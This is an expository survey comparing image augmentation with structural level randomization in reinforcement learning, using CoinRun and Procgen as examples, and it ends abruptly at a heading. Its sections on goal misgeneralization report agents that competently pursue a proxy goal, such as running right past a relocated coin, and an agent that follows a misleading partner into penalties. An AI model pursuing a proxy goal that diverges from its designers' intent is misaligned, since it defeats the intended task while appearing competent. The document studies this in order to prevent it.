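# Observation augmentation versus structural randomization of goal-relevant features in reinforcement learning

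## What can be varied in training, and what an agent can get wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated or real robot. At each moment the environment is in some state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of the agent's character and the locations of obstacles. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. According to *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, this is one way RL differs from supervised learning, where every training example comes with its right answer.

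The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so as to raise the return, the total reward that the agent collects in an episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a coin now is worth a little more than the same coin later. In the words of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". That is true of the goal the designers set. Whether the trained agent pursues the same goal in a new situation is a separate matter.

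An agent that learns from images receives an observation, a picture that the environment's renderer draws from the state, instead of the state itself. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides the content of such a picture into the state, which matters for the task, and the surrounding context, which does not, such as the colour of a floor or the style of the buildings beside a road. The picture does not mark which parts matter, so the agent can learn this only from the reward, and it can score well even when it relies on the wrong parts.

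### CoinRun and its levels

Much of the research on such mistakes uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and earns reward only by touching a single coin at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie in between, and colliding with any of them kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on its character.

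A program generates the levels from random seeds, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later made CoinRun the first of 16 generated games in the Procgen Benchmark, all with the same 15 actions and the same image size. The hazards in the Procgen version of CoinRun are saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The generator chooses the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates and obstacles, the artwork and the backdrop. In Maze, another Procgen game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells. To test generalization, researchers usually train the agent on 500 levels (200 at the easy setting) and then test it on levels drawn from the full range.

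In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat a game of this kind as a family of environments, one for each level. A context, here the seed, stays fixed throughout an episode and determines everything about the level except the available actions. The agent's score is its expected return, averaged over the levels it may encounter. Four parts can differ between levels, and CoinRun has all four, but its generator varies only two.

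| Part of a level | In CoinRun | Does it vary between default levels? |
|---|---|---|
| How the renderer draws the state | Backdrop, artwork for ground and characters | Yes |
| Starting layout | Platforms, crates, hazards, position of the coin | Yes, but the coin stays at the far right |
| Dynamics | How far a jump carries, what a collision does | No |
| Reward | A fixed payment for touching the coin | No |

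The coin's position is part of the layout, not of the reward. Moving the coin changes where the agent earns its reward, but the agent is still rewarded for reaching the coin.

CoinRun is fairly typical in what it varies. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward, and 19 the dynamics. The first two are more common largely because repainting a scene or rearranging its objects takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and because an agent usually needs some indication of what to do if the reward rule changes between levels.

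### Two interventions and one ambiguous term

Observation augmentation transforms the image before the agent receives it, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours or painting over patches, but leaves the underlying state, dynamics and reward unchanged. Ma and colleagues point out that augmentation operates only on the finished image and has no access to the simulator's internal settings. Structural randomization changes the level itself by varying the layout, object positions, dynamics or reward location across training. A designer can use both methods.

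Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, give a compact way to see what a change of image can and cannot do. Write O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that a renderer with visual settings ξ turns state s into image o, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy answers image o with action a. If the policy looks only at the current image, its behaviour in each state is

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s),

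which is to say that one averages the policy's choices over the images the state might produce. The dynamics and the reward do not depend on ξ. A new backdrop can therefore raise or lower the return only by changing what the agent does in the same states. It cannot change how much reward an action leads to. Structural randomization can: put the coin behind the character, and running right no longer pays.

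A simulator can also change the colour of its walls before it renders the image, which falls between augmentation and structural randomization. The task stays the same, so the effect is close to that of augmentation, but a simulator can recolour one object and leave the rest unchanged, whereas a simple filter applied to the finished image has no information about which pixels belong to the coin. Procgen lets experimenters vary appearance and structure separately. The documentation of EnvPool, a software library that runs the Procgen games, lists separate options for backgrounds and themes and for the set of levels.

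"Domain randomization" broadly means training on environments sampled from a fixed distribution, but authors differ on what the distribution covers. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized mostly appearance (textures, camera characteristics, image noise), but also the number and shape of distractor objects on a table. Robotics researchers then extended the method to dynamics such as mass, friction and latency, according to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026).

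The term "domain randomization" is still used inconsistently. In *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, it means new lighting and surface materials. In *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), it means only new dynamics. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a robot simulator, uses the term for small shifts of the camera, new starting positions for a box and its target, and changes of brightness and contrast in the rendered image. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply it to any fixed distribution of levels, and Kirk and colleagues regard Procgen-style level generation as a form of it. In the 2018 CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that even a pure augmentation, covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, "closely resembles domain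 randomization". A claim that domain randomization does or does not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal therefore means little without knowing what was varied.

### Three failures in one game

Suppose a CoinRun agent does well in training and badly on new levels. The score alone is not enough to explain why, because an agent earns zero whether it falls into the first chasm or clears every chasm and runs past the coin to the far wall.

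One possible cause is a visual shortcut, where the agent relies on a rendering detail that predicts good actions only in training. In an invented example, every training level with a desert backdrop opens with a chasm. A policy that jumps whenever the backdrop is a desert will do well on these levels, but the character will walk into the chasm if the same level has a forest backdrop. Cherepanov and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, name background textures and colour statistics among the correlations that trained agents exploit.

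A goal-level proxy is an alternative goal whose pursuit earns the true reward in training but not elsewhere. In default CoinRun, the obvious candidate is "go right", because an agent that heads right and avoids obstacles will reach the coin in every training level. The problem is that reaching the end of the level coincides with collecting the coin, not that the reward function is wrong. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states, the agent receives the reward if and only if it collects the coin.

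If the coin is then somewhere else and the agent still competently goes right, as agents trained on the default game generally do, the failure is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation. In CoinRun, an agent with a capability failure dies on the way or gets stuck.

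The two are easy to tell apart in simplified examples but harder in general. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of the agent's path τ: the agent is pursuing some reward function, or it is a device executing a rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that the goal-seeking explanation makes the path more probable. The definition is only semi-formal because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, it does not specify what counts as low reward. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

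Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that runs right because it cannot jump up to the coin might count as having the wrong goal. They also use "goal" purely to describe behaviour, and do not require the network to represent a goal.

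One of their examples shows both failures in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed just as skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

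The three failures are not all of the same kind, because a visual shortcut is a cause, while a capability failure is a symptom that may have other causes. For example, the agent may never have learned to time its jumps. The distinction between a visual shortcut and a goal-level proxy can also be unclear. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent that afterwards heads for anything red would be both relying on a visual detail and pursuing the wrong goal.

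The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), measures that normally improve generalization may not help correct a wrong goal, or may even make the problem worse, because a more competent agent pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

### Levels that separate a goal from its proxy

Training does not weed out the wrong goal by itself because, as Shah and colleagues describe, two parameter settings of the same network can both perform well in training yet behave differently elsewhere. Which of them training produces depends on chance and on inductive biases, the kinds of solution that a given network and learning algorithm tend to find. In default CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" both lead to the coin, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.

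Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy earns less than the maximum true reward. In their example, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese in a maze, and the proxy is "go to the corner". A mouse that follows the proxy loses no true reward when the cheese is in the corner, but may miss the cheese when it is elsewhere.

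Regret measures the size of the loss as the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the policy gets. If a coin is worth 10, as in the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, and the discount factor is 0.999, the best return depends on how quickly an agent can reach the coin. Cobbe and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps per level, which gives a best return between about 9.5 and 6.1. In a default level, an agent that skilfully goes right gets this best return and has no regret. If the coin is instead on a high ledge halfway along, the same agent runs underneath it and earns nothing, so its regret is the full discounted value of the coin.

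Moving the coin does not always reveal whether an agent is pursuing it. If the coin lies on the ground in a passage that every route to the right must cross, an agent that only goes right picks it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such accidents happen so as not to mistake them for pursuit of the coin. A level can also distinguish pursuit of the coin from one proxy but not from another. The level with the coin on the ledge distinguishes it from "go right", but not from "go to anything yellow" if the coin is the only yellow thing in sight.

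Even a large amount of structural variation doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. The CoinRun generator can produce a million levels with different platforms, saws and backdrops, but the coin is always at the right end, so the levels don't separate the goal of reaching the coin from the proxy of going right.

The dispute is over which kind of variation removes which failure. Altering images would seem to fix visual shortcuts, and altering levels would seem to fix wrong goals. It is less clear whether altering images can ever change an agent's goal from "go right" to "reach the coin", and whether altering levels helps in general or only when it separates the coin from the right-hand wall.

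## The view that augmenting observations teaches an agent what to ignore

Suppose a CoinRun agent trains on many copies of the same frame, including one with its normal colours, one with a green tint, one shifted a few pixels to the left, and one with a black patch over part of the sky. The right action is the same for all of them. A policy that depends on the tint will do badly on most of the copies, so training favours features that all the copies share, such as the gap in the ground ahead. On this view, the way to remove a visual shortcut is to vary the detail it relies on until that detail no longer predicts anything.

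The core of the argument is sound. New visuals can change the return only by changing the agent's actions, so a policy that acts the same way on every image of a state loses no return when the visuals change. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to policies that act almost the same way across images. It gives an upper limit on the return lost under new visuals, which shrinks as the policy's choices on the old and new images become more similar. This is a reason to train for agreement, but the limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it is far too loose to predict a score.

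Augmentation is also easy to apply because it works on images the agent has already collected and needs no access to a simulator. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that such access is not always available. The designer also doesn't have to predict the exact backgrounds the agent will meet. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) argue in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* that a wide enough range of transformations will probably overlap with the unseen changes.

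Ma and colleagues distinguish two assumptions behind augmentation. The first, optimality invariance, is that a transformation leaves the value of each action unchanged, so one stored experience can serve as several and the agent needs less practice. The second, prior-based diversity, is that the designer knows roughly how future images may differ and can widen the range of training images to match. Many of the prominent early results concern the first assumption, and an agent can learn faster from augmented images without getting better at ignoring a new background.

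### What each transformation destroys and preserves

In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) sort transformations into geometric ones, which move pixels but keep their colours, and photometric ones, which change colour or lighting but leave pixels in place. Cutout, which covers part of the image, fits neither group well.

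| Transformation | What it does | What it destroys | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop or shift | Cuts out a random window, or slides the image a few pixels | Exact position in the frame, and sometimes a strip at the edge | Colours, shapes, distances between objects |
| Colour jitter | Adds noise to hue, saturation and brightness | Exact colours | Outlines, positions, most texture |
| Greyscale | Removes colour from some images | Hue | Brightness, outlines, positions |
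| Cutout | Covers a small patch with black or a random colour | Everything under the patch | Everything else |
| Random convolution | Replaces each pixel with a random mixture of the colours around it | Colours and fine texture | Large shapes and layout |
| Overlay | Blends in an unrelated picture | Plain backgrounds, contrast | Layout, and a faint version of the original colours |
| Flip or rotation | Mirrors or turns the image | Left and right, or up and down | Colours, shapes, distances between objects |

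The shifts are often small. Images in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent must balance or move, are typically 84 by 84 pixels. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) pad each image with 4 pixels on every side, repeating the edge pixels, then crop a random 84-by-84 window. This shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. Raileanu and colleagues use a 12-pixel border on the smaller Procgen images.

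Agents often receive the last few frames together, because a single frame does not show speed. The transformation then has to be the same for every frame in the stack. If each frame were shifted by a different amount, a stationary saw would appear to move.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues compared six transformations on a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk. Without augmentation, the agent scored well below 200. Cropping raised the score to 920, while greyscale, cutout, colour jitter, flipping and rotation scored between 175 and 268. Cropping hides the edge of the picture and moves the rest, so they tested the two effects separately and found that moving the picture gave nearly all the benefit.

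That ranking holds for one task, where the agent was trained and tested in the same surroundings. Laskin and colleagues also trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with half of the available visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured cutout helped more than cropping in this test. The view would predict this result, since cropping does not vary the colours or textures that distinguish the themes.

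### When a transformation is valid

In image classification, a mirrored cat is still a cat. In a game, mirroring the picture may reverse which action is right. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore state a condition that a transformation f must satisfy:

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state s, action a and setting ν.

Here Q(s, a) is the Q-value, the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy, and ν is the random part of the transformation, such as how far to shift. (Writers on augmentation commonly use s for the stack of images as well as for the state behind it.) Raileanu and colleagues adapt the condition to algorithms that learn a policy π and a state value V, the expected return from a state before the agent chooses an action:

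V(s) = V(f(s, ν)) and π(a | s) = π(a | f(s, ν)).

To help an agent learn good behaviour, a transformation should leave the best action and its value unchanged. Flipping the image in CoinRun changes the best action, because the coin appears on the left while the button for running right still moves the character right. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, where a rotated image may no longer match the reward.

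Other transformations are valid in some games and invalid in others. Colour jitter is harmless if colour is decorative, but not if a red key opens only red doors. Cutout is valid when the patch covers sky, but not when it covers a saw that the character is about to hit. No general test can determine from the images alone whether a transformation is valid, because validity depends on values that the agent has yet to learn. The designer has to supply the knowledge of what matters, which augmentation then passes on to the agent.

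### RAD and DrQ: training on transformed images

The simplest method, RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data), changes only the images that the learning algorithm trains on. The agent plays and stores its experience as usual. At each training step, the program draws a batch of stored images, applies a random transformation to each stack of frames, and updates the network as if the agent had seen the transformed images.

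Laskin and colleagues reported that RAD, given only images, matched an agent with direct access to joint positions and velocities on 11 of 15 control tasks. On the Procgen game BigFish, cropping the images raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7 after training on 200 levels. An agent trained with cropping on only 100 levels scored 5.4, still higher than the unaugmented agent trained on 200.

The result did not carry over to Jumper, a navigation game. With 200 training levels, none of the eight transformations beat the unaugmented score of 6.0. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the need to cope with new map layouts in Jumper, which none of the transformations supply. Each score averages only three runs, but the contrast between the two games is large.

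DrQ (Data-regularized Q), which Kostrikov and colleagues developed at the same time, makes fuller use of the validity condition. It builds on algorithms with a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which moves its estimate for one moment towards a target made from the reward and its estimate for the next moment. If shifting the image leaves the true value unchanged, the critic's outputs for several shifted copies all estimate the same number, and their average is more reliable than any one of them.

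For each stored step from s to s′ with reward r, DrQ proceeds as follows:

1. It makes K randomly shifted copies of the next image s′ and has the policy choose an action a′ₖ for each.
2. It averages the critic's estimates to form the target, y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ).
3. It makes M shifted copies of the current image s and moves the critic's estimate for every copy towards the same y.

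Kostrikov and colleagues used K = M = 2 for the control tasks. With K = M = 1, DrQ reduces to RAD with shifts. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that DrQ's averaged targets vary less than RAD's, which may explain why DrQ often does better.

The original argument for DrQ was that augmentation reduces overfitting. Kostrikov and colleagues trained agents whose image-processing networks had between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. The larger networks scored worse without augmentation, but all sizes scored about the same when the images were randomly shifted, and much higher on the walking task than without the shifts. After 500,000 steps on that task, the full method scored 921, compared with 964 for an agent with direct access to the state.

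A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that the agent had learned to ignore position in the frame. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in these tasks stays fixed relative to the body, so tolerating shifts is of little use. When the experimenters trained a later version of DrQ on a running task, performance improved slightly after they switched the shifts off at 500,000 steps, but an agent trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress. This suggests that in this task the shifts mainly steadied early learning. DrQ's scores are good evidence that augmentation speeds up training but only weak evidence that it teaches an agent what to ignore.

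### DrAC: asking for the same answer on both images

Raileanu and colleagues found a flaw in simply swapping in transformed images when the algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that updates the policy several times on each batch of recent experience. After the first update, the data come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each action by how much more or less likely it has become:

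J(θ) = E[ (π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · Â(s, a) ].

The average runs over actions that the old policy took, and Â, the advantage, estimates how much better an action was than the policy's usual choice in that state. If RAD replaces s with f(s) in the policy being trained, the ratio becomes

π_θ(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s).

The ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, when the two policies are identical, but it can differ because nothing yet makes the network give the same output for the original and the transformed image. Suppose the policy jumps with probability 0.1 on the original image and 0.5 on a recoloured copy. The ratio is then 5 before any learning. PPO normally stops rewarding increases in the ratio beyond about 1.2, so if the jump turned out well, this sample contributes nothing to the policy update. The estimated gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy, is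 therefore biased.

Using the transformed image in both the numerator and the denominator would make the ratio start at 1, but would not solve the problem. The agent chose its actions based on the original images, so π_old(a | f(s)) is not the probability with which it chose them.

Data-regularized Actor-Critic (DrAC) leaves the PPO objective on the original images and uses the transformed images only in two penalties:

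G_π = KL[ π(· | s) ‖ π(· | f(s, ν)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s, ν)) )²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r (G_π + G_V)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only if they match. The first penalty pushes the policy to choose actions with the same probabilities on both images, and the second pushes the value estimates together. The weight α_r was 0.1 in the experiments. Training treats the outputs for the original image as fixed and adjusts only the outputs for the transformed one. Since neither penalty includes the reward, they train the policy to do on the transformed image whatever it already does on the original, whether or not that is correct.

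Because of this flaw, RAD did much worse than ordinary PPO on three Procgen games when the augmentation was greyscale or random convolution, whereas DrAC did as well as PPO or better. The gap narrowed when Raileanu and colleagues gave each method its best transformation for each game. DrAC's average test score was then 138 and RAD's was 131, on a scale where PPO scores 100. Both penalties contributed to DrAC's score, which was 127 with the policy penalty alone and 115 with the value penalty alone.

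### UCB-DrAC: choosing the transformation during training

No single transformation was best for every Procgen game. Cropping worked best on half of the 16 games, random convolution on CoinRun and Jumper, and colour jitter on Ninja, Climber and Miner. Raileanu and colleagues note that the best transformation is hard to guess by intuition, since Ninja and Jumper look alike but have different best transformations.

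UCB-DrAC automates the choice by treating the transformations as slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. Before each update, it selects the transformation f with the highest value of

R̄(f) + c √( log t / N(f) ).

R̄(f) is the agent's average return after the last ten updates that used f, N(f) is the number of times f has been chosen, and t is the number of updates so far. The second term, the "upper confidence bound", favours transformations that the program has seldom tried. The average covers only recent returns because a transformation that helps early in training may not help later. On Dodgeball the method soon settled on cropping, but on Ninja it took 15 million steps to settle on colour jitter because the transformations had similar effects early in training.

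Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 easy levels of each game, with ten runs per game. UCB-DrAC's average score was 19% above PPO's on the training levels and 40% above it on the full range of levels, a record at the time. The gains were uneven across games, with medians of about 2% and 19%. Some of the test gain must come from better learning in general, because the training score rose too. Using cropping in every game gave a test gain of 33%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the bandit.

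A more direct test of the view replaced the backdrop of an image with one from another Procgen game and measured how much the policy's choices changed. The average change was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between probabilities. Augmentation therefore reduced the policy's sensitivity to the backdrop, by about a third with UCB-DrAC, but did not eliminate it. Neither this measure nor the scores show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand wall.

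Flipping worked best for BossFight and rotation for CaveFlyer, although both are standard examples of transformations that can break the validity condition. Perhaps the condition matters less in those games, or perhaps a mild penalty for disagreement helps even when perfect agreement would be a mistake. Either way, a higher score does not prove that the transformation was valid.

### SVEA and SADA: stronger transformations

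Small shifts will not prepare an agent for a new colour scheme or a moving background. Stronger transformations might, but they have often made algorithms that learn Q-values unstable. Hansen and colleagues trace this instability to two causes. Transforming the next image makes the critic's target change randomly between updates. Training the critic only on heavily altered images also makes the task so hard that its estimates get worse even on unaltered images.

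The diagnosis is open to some dispute. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found in its experiments that random convolution in the target left the trained critic with a much larger bias but did not make the target vary much. Either problem, a highly variable target or a biased critic, is a reason to keep strong transformations out of the target.

Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA (Stabilized Q-Value Estimation under Augmentation), does this. It computes the target q from the next image without the strong transformation and trains the critic to match q on both versions of the current image:

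L = α (Q(s, a) − q)² + β (Q(f(s, ν), a) − q)², usually with α = β = 0.5.

The actor, the network that chooses actions, trains only on the ordinary images. It shares an encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, with the critic. The shared encoder is supposed to give the actor the critic's tolerance of altered images.

SVEA learned faster than DrQ in 27 of the 30 pairings of six transformations with five control tasks. In a simulated task where a robot pushed a cube to a target, ordinary DrQ succeeded in 26% of trials under new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Naively adding random convolution cut this to 12%, mostly because the agent hardly learned the task, while SVEA with the same transformation reached 48%.

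The choice of transformation still mattered. On the walking task with random colours, SVEA scored 760 with random convolution and 749 with overlays, against 520 for DrQ. With natural videos in the background, it scored 819 with overlays but only 612 with random convolution, less than DrQ's 682. On all five tasks with video backgrounds, overlays did better than random convolution, which still beat DrQ on three. Random convolution recolours a scene but adds no unrelated shapes, which may explain why it gave less protection against video backgrounds. Augmentation seems to work best against the kind of change it imitates, though some of the benefit carries over to other changes.

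Almuzairee and colleagues found a further limit of SVEA, which relies on the encoder to produce the same output for an original image and its altered version so that an actor trained only on originals can handle both. A convolutional network can learn to discard colour, but its output changes when the picture rotates or moves, so the actor receives inputs unlike any in its training. Even with colour changes, the critic's later layers may learn to ignore the change while the encoder does not, and the actor does not share those layers.

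Their method, SADA (Stabilized Actor-Critic under Data Augmentation), trains the actor on both versions directly. To limit the instability, it is selective about who sees what:

- When the actor learns, it chooses actions from both the ordinary and the transformed image, but the critic judges those actions from the ordinary image.
- When the critic learns, it estimates values from both images, but the target comes from the ordinary next image.

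Almuzairee and colleagues also built a benchmark with 12 kinds of test scene, including rotations and shifts as well as new colours and video backgrounds, because earlier benchmarks had tested mainly photometric changes. They report that SADA greatly improved stability and generalization across these changes. SADA lets augmentation cover more kinds of change, but the designer still has to choose transformations that leave the right action unchanged.

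### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods tend to focus less on the transformation itself and more on how the network processes the transformed observations. The developers of these methods ran the comparisons described here, so independent tests would be better evidence of how well the methods work.

Sun and colleagues observed that agents trained with SVEA still attended to different parts of the image once its appearance changed. Their method, Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning (SCPL), finds the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate, masks out the rest, and trains the critic to give the masked and full images the same value, for both ordinary and augmented images. A second component trains the encoder to predict rewards and what comes next, and a third penalizes differences in the policy's choices, much as DrAC does. On control tasks with the hardest video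 backgrounds, SCPL scored 14% higher on average than the best earlier methods. One weakness is that the mask depends on the critic, so if the critic already relies on the wrong object, the mask will keep that object in view.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters the encoder's output instead of the images. The researchers first found that new visuals changed this output mostly along a few directions in which it already varied during training. With new backgrounds, for example, the ten main directions accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average output. Their method adds random noise along those directions while the policy trains, in proportion to the normal variation in each. In their own test environment, a simple platform game, this raised the return by up to 20%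 over PPO.

This approach changes the original argument somewhat, because the noise does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant details. The policy learns to tolerate disturbance without learning which details to ignore. Equal noise in every direction made performance worse, and so did too much noise in the main directions. The advantage also shrank under inverted colours, which pushed the encoder's output in directions that had hardly varied in training.

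*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applies augmentation to agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions several steps ahead. These agents are especially vulnerable to new visuals because each prediction builds on the one before, so an error in reading the first image can grow with every step.

VIGOR gives half of each training batch a small shift and the other half a shift followed by an overlay. From either kind of image, the model is trained to predict the encodings of later frames that have only been given the small shift. A further penalty keeps the encoder's outputs for lightly and heavily altered versions of the same frame close together. On four simulated robot tasks with unseen visual changes, VIGOR's average score was 43.6% higher than that of the next best method, though its lead on locomotion and other control tasks was only 3.4%.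 The robot result also depends partly on unusually good runs, and the lead falls to about 16% when only the middle half of the scores is averaged.

Applying the strong transformation to the whole batch gave only 48% of VIGOR's score on the control tasks, so more augmentation was not better. VIGOR still generalized well when Park and colleagues replaced the overlay with other transformations, and they conclude that consistency inside the model matters more than the choice of transformation. SVEA, however, handled video backgrounds clearly better when trained with overlays than with random convolution.

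## The view that goal-relevant structure must vary

Cropping, recolouring or overlaying a CoinRun frame does not move the coin, so going right is the correct response to every copy. An agent could respond identically to all of them and still be aiming for the right-hand wall. On the second view, training teaches the intended goal only if it includes cases where the goal and the proxy require different behaviour. The designer therefore has to vary the levels, specifically whatever allowed the agent to earn reward by following the proxy.

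In their slides on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a new contrast setting that corrupts what the agent sees. When the coin is moved instead, the picture looks normal and the agent plays well, but it goes to the wrong place.

The argument for the view is short. Write V(π; θ) for the true return that policy π expects in level θ, and let π̃ be a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a non-distinguishing level, such a policy also earns the best possible true return. Averaging over any collection of non-distinguishing levels therefore gives

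E[ V(π̃; θ) ] = E[ max_π V(π; θ) ].

No policy can exceed the right-hand side, however many levels the collection contains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that these levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. If a fraction α of the levels are distinguishing, π̃ loses α times its average regret in those levels, and this loss is the only signal available to training.

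Taken literally, "only if" is too strong, because an agent trained on default CoinRun might still learn to seek the coin if its inductive biases favour coins over walls.

Varying the environment without varying its goal-relevant structure may even be a precondition for the problem. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) point out that agents trained in too uniform an environment tend to memorize simple action sequences, which fail when anything changes. Varied layouts give an agent the general skill that it can then use to pursue the wrong goal.

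### What each kind of variation can separate

Structural randomization covers several kinds of change, and most of them leave "go right" intact.

| What varies | What it can separate | What it leaves together in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of walls and platforms | General skill at running and jumping from a memorized route | The coin and the right-hand end |
| Positions of other objects | Avoiding saws wherever they are from jumping at fixed points | The coin and the right-hand end |
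| Dynamics | Adjusting to how far a jump carries from assuming a fixed distance | The coin and the right-hand end |
| Location of the reward | Reaching the coin from going right | The coin and its colour |

The first three rows have exceptions, because whether a change separates the goal from a proxy depends on the proxy. If the coin always lay beside a crate, the agent might learn to look for crates, and moving the crates independently of the coin would expose that. Changing the dynamics can also separate two proxies. If the character can pass through the right-hand wall, "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" lead to different behaviour.

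### Randomized dynamics in robotics

Roboticists took up dynamics randomization to solve a different problem. A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real robot because the simulator gets friction, mass or delays slightly wrong. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each episode, the program drew a new set of physical parameters μ, and training maximized the average return over all such draws:

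E_μ [ E_τ [ Σₜ rₜ ] ], where τ is the path that the policy produces under μ.

The 95 parameters included the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Some varied very widely. Joint damping, for example, ranged from 0.2 to 20 times its default value. The policy did not receive the parameters, but it could infer how the arm and puck were behaving from its memory of past states and actions.

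On the real arm, this policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomization failed in all ten. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of randomization, because the second policy also lacked memory. A memoryless policy trained with randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, so randomization accounts for most of the difference and memory for the rest. The full policy also succeeded 91% of the time when the experimenters stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change it had never encountered before.

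Peng and colleagues then held some parameters fixed during training to see which mattered. The success rate fell to 64% when they fixed the arm's masses, 48% when they fixed the puck's friction, and 29% when they fixed the delay between actions. It fell furthest, to 25%, when they left out the random noise on the sensor readings. The noise changes the policy's observations but not the physics, so even this standard example of dynamics randomization depends partly on varied observations.

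The experiment shows that varied physics can prevent capability failures, but it did not test goals. The target position changed at random in every episode, and the policy received it as an input, so a habit such as "push the puck to the left" would have failed most of the time. In CoinRun, weakening the character's jump would still leave the coin at the right-hand end.

### Moving the coin

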